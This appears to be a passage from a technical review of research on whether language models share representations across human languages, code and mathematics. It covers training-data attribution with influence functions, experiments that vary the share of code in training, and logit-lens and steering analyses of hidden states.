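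Shared words seem unnecessary for similar structure, since these models had no tokens in common and still arranged sentences in much the same way. But sharing inside one model requires more than similar structure. In the Goldfish experiment, the researchers linked the languages with several thousand translations, whereas a single model trained on mixed text has to find the link itself. The model trained on Gaber and colleagues' copies of English did not find it until the copies shared some tokens. The two findings may support each other. If prose in two languages already produces matching structures, a modest number of shared tokens could be enough to align the rest, which would explain why 330 tokens made such a difference.

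### When shared concepts appear during training

*When Meanings Meet* examines how early in training a model begins to share concepts between languages. It tests 26 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of EuroLLM-1.7B, a European multilingual model. The researchers averaged the hidden states for a concept such as MILL over translation prompts in many languages, then inserted the average into a prompt for translating "skirt" between two other languages. If the model produced the word for "mill" in the target language, it could use a representation built entirely from other languages.

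For most language pairs, this worked about as well as asking for a translation of "mill" directly, even at early checkpoints. Hidden states from English alone worked about equally well throughout, so there was no sign of a long period in which English had its own concepts that the other languages did not yet share. Translation to and from less common languages, such as Estonian and Finnish, improved again in the last tenth of training, when the developers added translations between many languages instead of mostly to and from English.

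The 26 EuroLLM checkpoints cover 4 trillion tokens and are about 150 billion tokens apart on average, so even an "early" checkpoint can come after many billions of tokens. Howe and Wingate trained much smaller models on 767 million tokens each of English and Chinese Wikipedia, and a common tokenizer gave results little better than two separate ones. Models may therefore represent languages separately at first and stop doing so before the first EuroLLM checkpoint. EuroLLM's training data also included translated texts from the beginning, which gave the model direct evidence of which words correspond. The study can therefore show when the shared concepts appeared, but not whether shared words produced them.

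Some of the apparent improvement also came from a change in behaviour rather than better French. The French word "avocat" can mean a lawyer or an avocado, and the averaged hidden states made the model choose "attorney" because the other languages don't have that ambiguity.

### Joining facts from separate documents

The experiments so far each test one fact, rule or concept in two forms. A model that recalls named ideas well also has to combine different facts about them, such as a theorem's formula from one document and its uses from another. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein and colleagues, 2024) tested this by further training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents that never state the answer. In one experiment, thousands of short documents gave the distance or direction from "City 50337" to various known cities, all at least 2,000 kilometres away. A single distance fits many places, but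 the documents together identify Paris. Across five such cities, GPT-3.5 gave the correct name 56 per cent of the time, without seeing the documents again or reasoning in writing.

The label "City 50337" only marks which documents are about the same place, without describing Paris. A theorem's name does much the same for the documents that discuss it.

In another experiment, GPT-3.5 was further trained on Python files. About half of the files called a function with a meaningless six-letter name and printed its output for one input, and the rest combined or modified some of the functions. The 19 functions included *x* + 14 and *x* mod 2. After training, the model could write correct definitions for most of the simple functions, work out which input gives a certain output, and answer questions in English as well as Python. It could therefore use in prose what it had learned from code. However,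 each function had the same six-letter name in both, and the model already knew arithmetic and Python from its original training.

Treutlein and colleagues also tried a version without names. Each document showed three input-output pairs from one of two hidden functions, with only a general instruction such as "Map the input to the output." The models learned to produce almost exactly the right outputs, but when asked to identify the two functions, they did only somewhat better than the baseline. A name therefore helps but is perhaps not essential. The comparison isn't clean, because the model had to learn a mixture of two functions and the prompt format could itself have served as a label. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) suggests that a related kind of inference explains why models absorb more from sources whose statements fit later training examples.

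But shared words don't guarantee a link. Models trained on statements of the form "A is B" often fail to answer questions that start from B, which is known as the *reversal curse*. The words are the same in both directions, but the training objective isn't symmetrical. If every document gives the name of Bayes' theorem before the formula, training makes the formula more likely after the name but doesn't directly make the name more likely after the formula. A model could then recite the formula when given the name but fail to name the theorem when given the formula.

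The reversal curse doesn't seem to have affected the functions in *Connecting the Dots*, since the model could recover inputs from outputs although it had always seen the inputs first. Treutlein and colleagues suspect this is because the functions were simple and the model already knew how to invert them. A model can't work out an arbitrary name from the formula in the same way.

Two-step questions are harder still. To say what people commonly eat in City 50337, a model has to link the city to its country and the country to its food. When the alternatives were foods from neighbouring countries, GPT-3.5 gave the right one an average probability of 57 per cent. But only the identity of the city was new, since the model had already learned about French food. A stricter test is to apply one newly learned function to the output of another when no training document combines the two. On this test,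 GPT-3.5 beat the baseline by only 6 per cent, even though its training included examples of combining other functions.

Making models larger has not removed these failures. Howe and Wingate cite a 2025 study by Goldman and colleagues in which leading models, answering without step-by-step reasoning, consistently failed to recall facts when asked in a different language from the only one in which Wikipedia contains them. They also cite a 2026 study by Calderon and colleagues, which found many facts that leading models can complete in a Wikipedia-like passage but cannot give as the answer to a question. The passage and the question share a language and most of their words, and differ only in form.

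Sharing words between formats can make recall worse. Howe and Wingate trained a model with 35 million parameters on facts about 15,000 invented people, written as biographies, as questions and answers, or as both. Trained on biographies alone, the model could complete 84 per cent of the facts in a biography. Trained on both formats, it could complete 52 per cent if each format had its own tokens, but only 19 per cent if they shared ordinary tokens. Every version trained on the questions answered them almost perfectly. The model had too little capacity for both formats, and separate tokens apparently reduced the loss in biography recall. A larger model might have had room for both.

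### From languages to mathematics and code

None of these experiments varies the words that code and prose share. Howe and Wingate mention functions written in both Python and Haskell, and propositions written in both formal and natural language, as examples of the general problem, but test neither.

In some ways, code should be easier to link to English prose than a foreign language is. Identifiers and comments are full of English words, digits look the same in both, and programming manuals put code beside explanations of it. Mathematical notation usually appears within ordinary sentences. If a few hundred frequent shared tokens can link two copies of English, prose and code may well share enough tokens too.

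However, code and prose differ in more ways than two copies of English, which are identical in every other respect. One set of shared tokens gave a score of 51.7 between the two copies of English. When Gaber and colleagues replaced the matching Arabic words with the same tokens and left the rest of the Arabic unchanged, the score between English and Arabic was only 1.6. The tokens covered less of the Arabic text, which explains part of the gap, and differences between the languages may explain the rest. Code also differs from English in grammar, and many tokens that appear in both, such as `%`, "class" and "string", have different meanings in each.

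Code and prose also differ in what they express. Encyclopedias in different languages contain many of the same facts, whereas a program containing `47 % 7` uses division without describing it. Experiments with invented companies are therefore most relevant to facts about named ideas, which appear mainly in prose, comments and documentation. They provide less evidence about whether a model calculates a remainder the same way in code and prose. The Python functions in *Connecting the Dots* are closer to that case, though the experiment never removed the name linking the code to the question.

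A direct test would adapt the method of the two Englishes. Researchers could train two models on the same text, one with the usual tokens and one with a separate set of tokens for code, so that `remainder` in a program and "remainder" in a textbook start as unrelated tokens. They could then teach both models invented functions through code alone and ask about them in prose, identifying the functions by a few shared labels. If the model with separate tokens did as well as the other, shared words beyond those labels would not be needed.

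## Which training documents an answer draws on

That test would require training two large models from scratch. It takes less computation to start with a finished model and estimate which of its training documents made a particular answer more likely. If a Python function in the training data made a correct prose answer more likely, the model probably used something it learned from code.

### How influence functions work

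Suppose a model gives the correct remainder when 47 is divided by 7, and we want to know how much one textbook page contributed. The direct method is to remove the page, train the model again and see how the probability of the answer changes. Doing this for every document would take millions of training runs. *Influence functions*, a technique from 1970s statistics, use the already trained model to estimate how the probability would change.

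Instead of removing the page, they consider giving it slightly more weight. Let *L*(*x*, θ) be the loss on document *x*, a measure of how badly a model with parameters θ predicts it. Training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss over all *N* documents. If page *x* gets extra weight ε, the best parameters become

θ(ε) = the θ that minimises (1/*N*) Σ *L*(*x*ᵢ, θ) + ε *L*(*x*, θ)

The influence of the page is the rate at which log *P*(answer | question) changes as ε rises from zero:

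influence = −∇log *P*(answer | question) · *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*x*, θ)

The gradient ∇*L* is the direction that increases the loss on the page fastest, and the minus sign reverses it. The Hessian *H* is a matrix that describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by its inverse keeps the parameter change small in directions that would sharply raise the loss on the other documents, and allows a larger change elsewhere. The dot product then gives the effect of that change on the answer.

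For example, suppose a model with one parameter predicts the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 with a single value, and its loss is half the squared error. The best value is the mean, 6, and *H* is 1, so the influence of the 10 on the prediction is 10 − 6 = 4. Removing the 10 lowers its weight by 1/5, so the estimated change in the prediction is −4/5 = −0.8. The true change is −1, since the mean of the other four numbers is 5.

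For a model with 7 billion parameters, *H* would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. The EK-FAC method makes this manageable by treating the layers as independent and approximating each layer's part of *H* with much smaller matrices. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied influence functions to models with up to 52 billion parameters, up from a previous maximum of 300 million.

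The formula also assumes that training ended at a true minimum of the loss, which is rarely the case for language models. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reviews this and other problems. The usual mathematical fixes change what the formula estimates, so it no longer matches the effect of removing a document and retraining. Even that effect is partly noise, because two training runs on the same data can produce different models. Scores for single documents can also miss the combined effect of a group. If a thousand pages state Bayes' theorem, removing any one of them may change almost nothing, even though removing them all would have a large effect.

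### Documents behind facts and calculations

The main study of this kind for mathematics and code is *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, by Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024). They examined two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Ranking every training document for one question would take about as much computation as the original training, so they sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as which mountain is the tallest, and 40 that required calculation. For the calculations, the smaller model had 20 two-step arithmetic problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and 20 questions about the slope of a line through two points. The larger model had the same slope questions and 20 linear equations.

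The 500 most influential documents included the answer for 55 per cent of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30 per cent with the larger one, sometimes in Spanish or Portuguese. For the calculations, Ruis and colleagues found the answer in the top 500 only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger one, though for 13 of the 20 sums they found steps of the solution in lower-ranked documents in the sample.

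The same documents tended to influence the answers to all calculation questions of one type. A document that raised the probability of a correct answer to one slope question usually did so for other slope questions too, whereas most factual questions depended on different documents. Control questions that looked similar but needed no calculation mostly lacked this pattern. Some of the correlation came from how the models laid out their steps, but most seemed to come from the procedure for solving the problem. Individual documents also had less influence on answers to calculation questions than on answers to factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer.

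Many of the influential documents for the slope questions gave a general method. Documents with the formula or a program for it were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. Ruis and colleagues found 7 different documents that calculated a slope in code and 13 that gave the equation. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where many posts combine code with explanations, supplied ten times as many of the top documents for the calculations as random sampling would have, and other sources of code supplied about twice as many as random sampling. Code was similarly over-represented among the documents that made the answers *less* likely, so it had a strong effect but did not always help.

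This suggests that models apply what they learned from formulas and programs to prose. But one of the influential documents, a JavaScript function, contains the comment "Calculate the slope", and an influential mathematics exercise also uses the word "slope". The documents share both a procedure and its name with the questions, and influence scores don't show which of the two mattered. They also don't show whether the model represents the procedure in the same way in code and in prose, because the parameter changes from one training document could help with both kinds of text through separate representations.

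### Later attribution studies

Ruis and colleagues tested their method on a smaller dataset used for further training. Removing influential examples and then retraining lowered accuracy more than removing random examples did. They did not repeat this test with the original training documents. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) casts doubt on the whole approach and attributes earlier successes to the particular cases that researchers chose.

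Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence estimates identify the sentences a model learned from by retraining small models from scratch. They removed every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical construction or both names in a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. For less common names, they also removed sentences containing only one of the two. They kept the cases that the original model had learned and the retrained one had not, so the removed sentences should have been responsible. They then counted how many of the ten sentences ranked most influential came from the removed set or, for facts, contained both names. The best result was 86 per cent, for sentences such as "There are few cars". For facts, it was at most 35 per cent in one collection of texts and 26 per cent in Wikipedia.

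With one common version of the method, two thirds of the top-ranked Wikipedia sentences contained only one of the two names, and 19 per cent contained both. The sentences with one name may still have contributed, for instance by making "Warsaw" a more likely answer in general. Sindlinger and colleagues used models far smaller than Command R, trained each only once and removed sentences imperfectly, so these percentages may not hold for Command R. Still, their results mean that a document's absence from the top of a ranking is weak evidence that it didn't affect the answer. This weakens the claim that models do not retrieve answers to calculations. The contrast between calculations and factual questions is more robust, since Ruis and colleagues used the same method for both.

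Attribution also shows that mathematics and code examples influence each other's results during later stages of training. Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, further trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 100,000 mathematics examples and 75,000 programming examples. The most influential examples for a mathematics test were mostly mathematical, but code examples also contributed. For a Python test, they were mostly code, with some contribution from mathematics. Among the mathematics examples, problems with an unknown such as *x* helped most with code.

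In a second model, Kou and colleagues found that hard mathematics problems and easy programming tasks were the most useful combination. Retraining with more of both raised the score on a mathematics competition from 10 to 20 per cent and on a programming test from 33.8 to 35.3. The retraining changed the difficulty of the examples but not their notation, so it doesn't confirm the transfer between mathematics and code. Kou and colleagues also measured the influence of single sentences by deleting them from an example and recomputing the example's score. Researchers could delete the word "slope" from a program in the same way and see whether the program still influences answers in prose.

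The most direct follow-up is *Programming by Backprop* (2025), by Cook, Sapora and colleagues, including Ruis. They point out that earlier work had not isolated whether training on a procedure's code is enough for a model to carry the procedure out. They generated Python functions that turn one whole number into another, and gave them made-up names such as "Zibble". The training data contained both code and worked word problems for 100 functions, but only code for another 100. The model could then often solve word problems about the second group. In one comparison, the code for an algorithm was about as useful as 100 worked examples. However, to learn how code relates to results, the model also needed the worked examples for the first group, either before or after it saw the code for the second.

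Cook and colleagues also replaced the code with equivalent descriptions in English, and the models learned less well. This suggests that shared words weren't what mattered most, since the questions were in English too. But the prompts still had to identify the right function, and a made-up name can do that, just as "City 50337" did for facts scattered across documents. The experiment therefore shows that learning can transfer from code to prose, but not that it can do so without a common label. *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations* (2026) reports that models given further training on invented algorithms in Python alone could also use them in other programming languages.

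### Changing the share of code

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cautions that the documents that influenced a model most are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next. To find out whether code improves performance on prose or mathematics, researchers have to change the amount of code in the training data and train again.

Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with between 0 and 100 per cent code. Scores for reasoning in prose were highest with 25 per cent code, at 3.4 per cent above the score without code. They remained above the score without code up to 75 per cent code, then fell, and were 18.3 per cent below it when the model was trained only on code. Scores for world knowledge fell as the share of code rose, by 3.4 per cent at 25 per cent code and 31 per cent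 at 75 per cent code. (These changes are relative, so a rise from 50 to 55 points would count as 10 per cent.) The order of training also mattered. Models trained first on code and then mostly on text scored 8.8 per cent higher on reasoning than models trained only on text.

When the total amount of training data is fixed, adding code means removing something else. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, therefore also ran a version that kept prose at 132 billion tokens and added code to it. They trained models with 374 million parameters from five random starts for each mixture. In one test, the models translated sentences such as "A hedgehog ate the cake on the bed" into logical notation when familiar phrases appeared in new positions. The fitted trend from no code to all code was a gain of about 15 points when the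 total was fixed, and 16.5 points when code was extra. The models' ability to balance brackets hardly changed, so it does not explain the gain. Code also improved multiple-choice arithmetic, though with a fixed total the benefit peaked when code made up 40 to 50 per cent of the data.

Training on more code made the models worse at turning active sentences into passive ones, at general knowledge and at understanding indirect answers. They got worse even when the amount of prose stayed the same, so a loss of prose cannot be the whole explanation. Across a large set of tasks, more code mainly widened the spread of scores, with large gains on some tasks and losses on others.

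Later studies have found more cases where code hurts. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compared training mixtures with 25, 35 and 45 per cent code. Among models with a billion parameters, those trained on more code tended to score lower on two tests of everyday physical reasoning (correlations of −0.94 and −0.77) and higher on a test of social reasoning (0.51). *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) examined reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards correct solutions. It found that reinforcement learning on programming problems improved coding but harmed mathematics.

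The evidence from further training on examples is unclear. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) compared 14 models before further training and after training on code, prose or an equal mix. Training that included code gave the best result on 64 per cent of prose tasks and 86 per cent of tasks in mathematics and code understanding. But two of the three training sets included code, so if some further training always helped, one of those two would give the best result about 67 per cent of the time by chance.

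### Code with and without explanations

The largest of these experiments contradicts the idea that code generally helps mathematics. *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of 10 trillion tokens and separated pure code, with comments and explanations removed, from documents that combine code with prose. It compared models trained with and without the pure code, keeping the mixed documents in both cases. With pure code, mathematics scores were 14.4 per cent lower on average. They were 22.6 per cent lower on MATH, a set of competition problems, and 47.2 per cent lower on harder olympiad problems, but 0.4 per cent higher on school word problems.

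Part of this loss probably occurs because code takes up room that other training data could fill. When Zhao and colleagues removed the code, they replaced it with more of everything else, including mathematics. Their result shows that code is a poor substitute for that mixture, but not necessarily that it damages mathematical ability. Petty and colleagues added code while holding the amount of prose fixed, but Zhao and colleagues did not run the equivalent test for mathematics.

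Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found benefits because their "code" included documents with explanations. Other results fit this suggestion, including the prominence of Stack Exchange in the study by Ruis and colleagues. When Aryabumi and colleagues replaced 15 per cent of the data in a code-only model with discussions of code and notebooks, reasoning in prose improved by 6.3 per cent. *Nemotron-CC-Math* (2025), a collection of mathematical web pages, kept the code snippets in those pages, and models trained on it became better at programming.

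Documents that put code beside an explanation fit the vocabulary claim, because they contain the words that join the two. But they also contain more prose, more worked steps and different problems. Aryabumi and colleagues got an even larger improvement, 9 per cent, by replacing only 10 per cent of the code with carefully checked Python problems, so quality matters too. Zhao and colleagues did not test their explanation directly by removing the mixed documents.

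To test the effect of structure, researchers trained a simple classifier to tell code from other text and used it to select mathematical documents laid out like code, with indented steps and many symbols. Replacing part of the mathematics data with these documents raised mathematics scores by 17.6 per cent on average, though scores on school word problems fell by 6.3 per cent. Programming scores fell by only about 1 per cent. The selected documents were also much longer than ordinary ones, so the benefit may have come from more detailed solutions rather than the layout.

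Training on one kind of data can improve performance on another even when the two share no vocabulary. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) reports that models did better on ordinary language, code and informal mathematics after first training on abstract data from simple algorithms. In one test, training on sequences of balanced brackets raised accuracy at finding an item in a long text from 10 to 98 per cent. Brackets contain no words and express no concept such as slope or remainder, but training on them may teach a model to keep track of what came earlier, which is useful in almost any text. Code could improve performance on prose in the same way, even if the model never linked a function to its description.

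## Reading a model's intermediate states as English words

Researchers can study what a model does internally when it reads code by converting its hidden states into words. This is more direct than changing the training data, which can show that code improves performance on prose but not how the model processes code. When a model trained mostly on English reads a sum or a Python program, the hidden states in its middle layers often convert to English words that fit the meaning. It is less clear whether those words reveal a shared concept or only reflect the dominance of English in training.

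### The logit lens

The *logit lens*, a method from 2020, takes the hidden state *h*ₗ after an intermediate layer *l* and applies the unembedding to it, as if no layers were left:

*P*ₗ(token) = softmax(*O*·*h*ₗ)

*O* is the unembedding matrix, with one row per token. In practice, a normalisation step usually comes before *O*. The lens leaves out whatever the later layers would add to *h*ₗ.

Suppose a model is about to complete `47 % 7 ==`, and its vocabulary contains only `5`, with the row (1, 0), and "five", with the row (0.6, 0.8). If the hidden state in a middle layer is (1, 2), `5` scores 1 and "five" scores 2.2, so the lens gives "five" a probability of 77 per cent. If the later layers add (3, −2), the final hidden state is (4, 0), and `5` scores 4 while "five" scores 2.4. The model answers `5` with a probability of 83 per cent.

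Training fits the unembedding only to final hidden states, so it can give misleading results when applied to earlier ones. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that in one model the lens favoured certain tokens in almost every layer, whatever the text. A high probability for a word therefore means little without a comparison. The lens can also miss information that a model uses later because, as Lincroft and colleagues point out, that information may never appear as a top-ranked token. Concepts without a single-token name, such as Bayes' theorem, are especially easy to miss and may require other methods, such as searching for a subspace or using a dictionary of features.

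Belrose and colleagues' alternative, the *tuned lens*, changes the hidden state to *A*ₗ*h*ₗ + *b*ₗ before decoding it. They train *A*ₗ and *b*ₗ separately for each layer so that the decoded output matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This removes much of the bias, but it may also remove the intermediate word. In the example above, a tuned lens would output `5` where the ordinary lens outputs "five".

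### Expressions with the same meaning

Wu and colleagues named their semantic hub hypothesis after a neuroscience theory that one brain region combines what people know from sight, hearing and other sources. Under their hypothesis, which is close to the sharing claim, the similar hidden states occur in a model's middle layers. If one language dominates the training data, the logit lens should also be able to turn these states into words of that language.

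The raw similarity of two hidden states is hard to interpret, because a model's hidden states can all point in roughly the same direction. Diera, Galke Poech and Tichy (2026), in *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models*, found average cosines of 0.74 to 0.98 between randomly paired programs in three code models. Wu and colleagues therefore test whether an expression is closer to its match than to an unmatched one:

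cos(*h*(5+3), *h*(five plus three)) > cos(*h*(5+3), *h*(nine plus four))

The first test compared 5,260 English sentences with their Chinese translations in four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. In all four, the intermediate states for a sentence and its translation were more similar than those for unmatched sentences, most clearly in the middle layers.

For arithmetic, they wrote 1,123 sums and products in both numerals and English, and compared every numeral expression with every English one. Exact translations such as "5+3" and "five plus three" had very similar hidden states, as expected, since the embeddings of numerals and number words are already close before the first layer. Pairs such as "5+3" and "two plus six" are more interesting because they have the same value but no numbers in common. Across 13,293 such pairs, the hidden states were more similar than for pairs with different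 values.

Some of that similarity may come from the size of the numbers. The second number always had a single digit, so two sums with the same value start with nearby numbers, as in "85+5" and "eighty-four plus six". Comparing them with sums whose value is one higher or lower would be a stricter test. The last hidden state may also contain the answer already. The similarity would then show that the model represents that answer in the same way, but not necessarily that it represents addition in the same way.

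Wu and colleagues' best-controlled similarity test uses logical notation. The COGS dataset pairs sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" with formulas that mark Eleanor as the agent of the sale, Evelyn as the recipient and the cake as the thing sold. Each sentence was more similar to its own formula than to others, but a sentence and its formula also share words such as "Eleanor" and "cake". Wu and colleagues therefore took 2,233 sentences with two names and swapped the names in each formula, so that Evelyn became the seller. Each sentence was still more similar to its original formula than to the swapped one, although both contain the same words. Shuffling the parts of the formula did not change this result. Only BLOOM, a multilingual model, did little better than chance.

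There is no equivalent result for code, so the evidence for code is narrower than the evidence for arithmetic. Wu and colleagues considered comparing Python functions with their English descriptions, but they report in a footnote that the correspondence was "often too abstract and non-exact" to produce similar hidden states. This exception is important because the sharing claim for code depends on a link between a function and its description. The pairs may be a poor match, or the model may represent functions and descriptions differently.

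Diera and colleagues' results suggest that the match is weak. They took each model's hidden states for 100 English descriptions of programming problems and for the 100 solutions, and tried to find the solution to each problem by ranking the programs by similarity to its description. A correct program scores 1 if it ranks first, 1/2 if it ranks second, 1/3 if it ranks third and so on. Even after they fitted rotations on other problems to align the hidden states, the best average score was 0.141. Random ordering would give about 0.052, so the hidden states for descriptions and programs share some information, but not much.

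### English words inside Python

Wu and colleagues had no matched pairs for code, so they relied on the logit lens. They had already found that when Llama-3 reads Chinese, the English translation of the next word is more probable than the actual Chinese word from about layer 17 to layer 31 of 32. The result for arithmetic was weaker. After text such as "8=5+", the word "three" and the numeral `3` had similar probabilities until about layer 25, and then the numeral became more probable.

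The code experiments used Llama-2 and MBPP, a collection of 974 short Python programs. An English speaker reading the list `[1.0, 2.0, 3.0]` aloud might say "and" after the second comma, where the model has to predict `3.0`. Across all 6,923 list commas in the collection, "and" was on average more probable than the actual next token in the middle layers and less probable in the final ones. It was also more probable than "or" and "not".

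This fits the idea that the model uses a shared representation of lists for prose and code. But "and" is one of the most common words in English and often follows a comma, so the model might favour it after any comma. "Or" and "not" are less common, so they are weak comparisons. Python commas that do not separate list items would be a better comparison.

The other experiment concerned function arguments. Wu and colleagues describe Python's `range` function as taking a start, an end and a step, so in `range(0, n)` the role of `0` is "start". For 540 arguments, they compared the hidden state just before the argument with the unembedding rows for its role and for the expression the programmer wrote. The hidden state was usually closer to the role in the early and middle layers, and to the written expression in the final layers. Wu and colleagues note that the role's name usually did not appear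 in the program, so the model must have learned it from other text, such as documentation.

The vocabulary claim predicts this kind of link, but "start" and "end" are also common identifiers in code, so the words may not have come from prose. The comparison also favours the role, because before the last layers a model may not yet have determined which variable comes next, and many plausible words would then score higher than the actual expression. Ruling this out would require comparing the correct role with the names of other roles.

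For English sentences, Wu and colleagues compared the probabilities of "agent", "recipient" and "theme" in the hidden state just before a person's name. "Agent" was almost always the most probable, whatever the correct role. After they subtracted each word's average probability, the correct role ranked highest in Llama-3, but Llama-2, which they used for the code experiments, showed no such pattern.

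### Steering with English words

These readings show that English words are close to some hidden states, but not that the model uses whatever the words stand for. To test this, Wu and colleagues steered the models. They took each direction from the difference between two contrasting words and added it, with strength α, at a chosen layer and position. For the `range` function, this gives

new *h* = *h* + α(*O*[start] − *O*[end])

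where *O*[start] is the row for "start" in the unembedding matrix. In the other experiments in the table, they subtracted hidden states instead of unembedding rows. They did so because words like "good" and its Spanish equivalent may have similar rows, in which case steering could work without any shared representation in the middle layers.

| Text being continued | Direction | Layer and position | Result |
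|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish or Chinese text | "Good" minus "Bad" | Layer 17, start of the text | Small changes in sentiment |
| Sums such as `4=1+` | Difference between two number words | Layer 25 (Llama-3) or 30 (Llama-2), at the plus sign | Over 90 per cent of 846 sums at the best strength |
| `range(` | "start" minus "end" | Layer 17 (Llama-2), at the bracket | Up to 67 per cent of 159 calls |

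The evidence from sentiment is the weakest. With Llama-3, steering towards "Good" raised the sentiment score of Spanish continuations from 0.143 to 0.159, but scores varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between runs. The score for Chinese hardly changed (0.178 to 0.179), and steering with the Chinese words for "good" and "bad" lowered it to 0.153. These results only weakly support Wu and colleagues' description of steering across languages as consistently successful.

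The arithmetic results are much clearer. After `4=1+`, a model would normally write `3`. Wu and colleagues wanted it to write `2` and then correct the sum, giving `4=1+2+1`. To get a hidden state for "three", they used a text such as "Eight equals to five plus", where the next word has to be "three". They got hidden states for two neighbouring numbers this way and added the difference between them at the plus sign. When they added it at the best strength, the model wrote the smaller number followed by `+1` in more than 90 per cent of cases.

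A direction taken from English prose therefore changes which numeral the model writes. Wu and colleagues also argue that the added `+1` shows a deeper effect on the model's reasoning. However, once the model has written `4=1+2`, the equation needs `+1` to be correct, and a model that can add would probably write it without any steering. The layers are also late, 25 and 30 out of 32, so the direction may carry a nearly finished answer rather than something the model uses to calculate. A later study by Naganna and colleagues gives more direct evidence about the calculation by identifying neurons that contribute to arithmetic whether it is written in symbols, code or word problems.

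In the code experiment, Wu and colleagues took all 159 calls in MBPP of the form `range(end)`, which counts from 0 up to a limit, and tried to make Llama-2 write the equivalent `range(0, end)`. They left out Llama-3 because it usually writes the longer form. Llama-2 wrote `0`, although the added direction would have made the word "start" more likely if it affected only the final prediction. The later layers must therefore have turned the direction into something suitable for Python. Python's documentation calls the second argument "stop" rather than "end", so the direction does not depend on the function's official argument names.

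A simpler explanation, though, is that `0` may already be the model's second most likely output, since programs often have it after `range(`. Any change that makes the most likely output less likely could then produce `0`. Adding random directions of the same strength would show how often this happens.

The logit lens may still be a good guide to where steering works. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) tested steering at each of the 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. In four of five groups of tasks, including arithmetic, steering worked best or nearly best at the layer chosen using the logit lens. The same was true of the tuned lens in only one group. This suggests that the logit lens measures something that later layers can use, even though it predicts the model's final answer less accurately than the tuned lens does.

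### From one programming language to another

Kargaran, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models*, avoided the problem of matching code with prose by matching code across programming languages. They collected 581 pieces of code, each available in seven languages, including C++, Java and Python, and had CodeLlama 7B and Llama 3.1 8B translate in both directions between each of the 21 pairs of languages. They took the ten most probable tokens at every layer and looked them up in an English dictionary and in lists of keywords from 22 programming languages.

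English words and programming keywords had almost no probability in the first half of the layers. Their probability rose sharply from about layer 15 and at first exceeded that of the correct token, which overtook them in later layers. In one translation from Java to Rust, the lens produced "interval", "range" and "until", none of which is a keyword in either language. Rust marks a range of numbers with two dots, so the words fit the meaning of the code. This is only one example, but it is stronger evidence than the appearance of "and" after a comma.

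The overall counts are less informative, partly because many keywords, such as `if`, `while` and `return`, are also English words. Apart from the language the model was writing, C++ and C# supplied the most keywords, but their keyword lists are also among the longest, so they had more chances to match.

Kargaran and colleagues also measured how often a piece of code was closer to its translation than to any other piece. Just before the last layer, the translation was closest about 90 per cent of the time on average. But the translations came from a website that keeps variable names the same across languages, so shared names probably explain some of the similarity. C# was the best match for the other languages overall, and Python was one of the worst.

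When Diera and colleagues corrected for the general similarity of hidden states and differences in program length, no single programming language was central. Ruby, Kotlin, Python and JavaScript were closest to English. Java was among the furthest, even though it shared the most tokens with the English texts, so the number of shared tokens doesn't explain which languages are closest. Diera and colleagues compared programs with randomly chosen descriptions, so the result measures how similar the two kinds of text are in general, not whether a model links a particular program to its meaning.

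Kargaran and colleagues also looked for neurons specific to one language. A neuron here is a single unit in a layer's feedforward network, and it counts as active when its value is above zero. They measured how often each neuron was active in English and in 11 languages used for programming, scaled these frequencies so that they add up to 1, and computed the entropy:

entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*

The entropy is 0 if a neuron is active in only one language and log 12 ≈ 2.48 if it is equally active in all twelve. They selected about 400 neurons per language from those with the lowest entropy, set them to zero and checked how much worse the model became at predicting text in each language.

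In Llama 3.1, this usually harmed the chosen language more than the others, but the difference was small for Java and C#. In CodeLlama, which was trained much more heavily on code, only English had a clearly separate set of neurons. Programming languages therefore seem to share many neurons. This overlap could reflect syntax rather than concepts, since Java and C# both use braces, semicolons and many of the same keywords. Neurons exclusive to one programming language were mostly in the last three layers, where the model has to produce the right notation.

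### A concept or a dominant language

An English word in a middle layer may be the lens's nearest match for a concept the model represents, or the model may be biased towards English until it has determined its output. Training data affects which language appears. Wu and colleagues find that when Baichuan-2, a model trained mainly on Chinese, processes English, its middle layers are closer to Chinese tokens.

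BLOOM is the most useful case because its training data contains a more even mix of languages. No language dominated its middle layers, and the tokens closest to its hidden states there were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. Yet its hidden states for English sentences and their Chinese translations were more similar than those for unmatched sentences. A model can therefore have similar hidden states for two languages even if the lens does not decode them as English.

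That conclusion depends partly on a lens that works badly on BLOOM. Belrose and colleagues found that in more than half of BLOOM's layers, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had just read. The lack of readable words may therefore come from the lens rather than from BLOOM itself. The similarity test does not have this problem, but BLOOM's poor result on logical notation suggests that it shares less between kinds of input than the other models do.

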